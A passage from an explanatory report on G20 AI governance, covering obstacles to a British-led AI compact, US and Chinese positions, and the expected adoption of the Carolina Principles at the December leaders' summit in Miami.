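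Getting agreement will still be difficult. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek report based on one by Politico, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies, disagreements within Britain and a tight timetable. The "coalition of the willing" in its headline would be easier to assemble, but Britain would lose the main advantage of working through the G20, which is having the United States and China in the same agreement.

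The American objection may depend on the form of the compact. Kratsios rejected global governance in February, saying AI could not lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralised control", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). The United States still endorsed the voluntary New Delhi declaration. If Britain lets each country choose who carries out the independent checks, Washington could nominate its own testing centre and deny accepting any international control. China might accept similar terms. But each government could then appoint a friendly examiner.

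Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, expects 2027 to be "hugely important for AI regulation". Britain will at least control the agenda that year, as the United States did in 2026. American officials used that control to leave safety out of the innovation group's brief, and Burnham can put it back.

### The leaders' summit in Miami

Ministers have supported the Carolina Principles since September, but G20 leaders had not adopted them by 5 December. The leaders are due to do so on 14 and 15 December at Trump National Doral, a resort near Miami owned by President Trump's family. The sherpas planned to hold their last negotiating session from 10 to 12 December, according to The Miami Focal's *Doral Prepares for Final Sherpa Meeting Ahead of G20 Leaders' Summit* (2026). No draft of the leaders' declaration seems to be public.

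*The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (Ceballos, 2026) reports that local experts expected AI to be a major topic. The leaders' essays in *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026), a magazine Global Governance Media produced with the G20 Research Group, suggest that they may approach AI differently. Xi's essay is titled "We need just, equitable artificial intelligence governance", Trump's is titled "Our future is very, very bright", and Burnham's covers AI, climate and Britain's plans for 2027.

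The leaders may spend little time on the wording. In July, *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) cited sources who said the United States had hollowed out the G20's agenda and saw the summit mainly as a setting for talks between Trump and Xi. On 4 December, Trump told reporters he still planned to meet Xi privately, according to Enikos. He did not expect Vladimir Putin to attend but said Russia would be represented. In November, *Cumbre del G20 en Doral* (Menéndez) confirmed that South Africa remained excluded.

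The principles will probably be adopted, because the ministers have agreed on the text and nobody has publicly withdrawn support. But a dispute over trade, debt or the war in Ukraine could prevent a joint declaration, as disputes over trade and debt did when the finance ministers met in Asheville. The ministers would then still back the principles, but adoption would have to wait for another occasion.

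If the leaders do agree on a declaration, their choice of verb will matter as much as it did in 2019. "Endorse" would give the Carolina Principles clear political support, "welcome" would give somewhat less, and "take note of" would be a setback for the hosts. The leaders will also have to decide whether to reaffirm the 2019 G20 AI Principles, as they did in 2023, 2024 and 2025. If they adopt the Carolina Principles and leave out the 2019 principles, a government that prefers the new advice will find it easier to treat the older principles as superseded, even though no one has withdrawn them.
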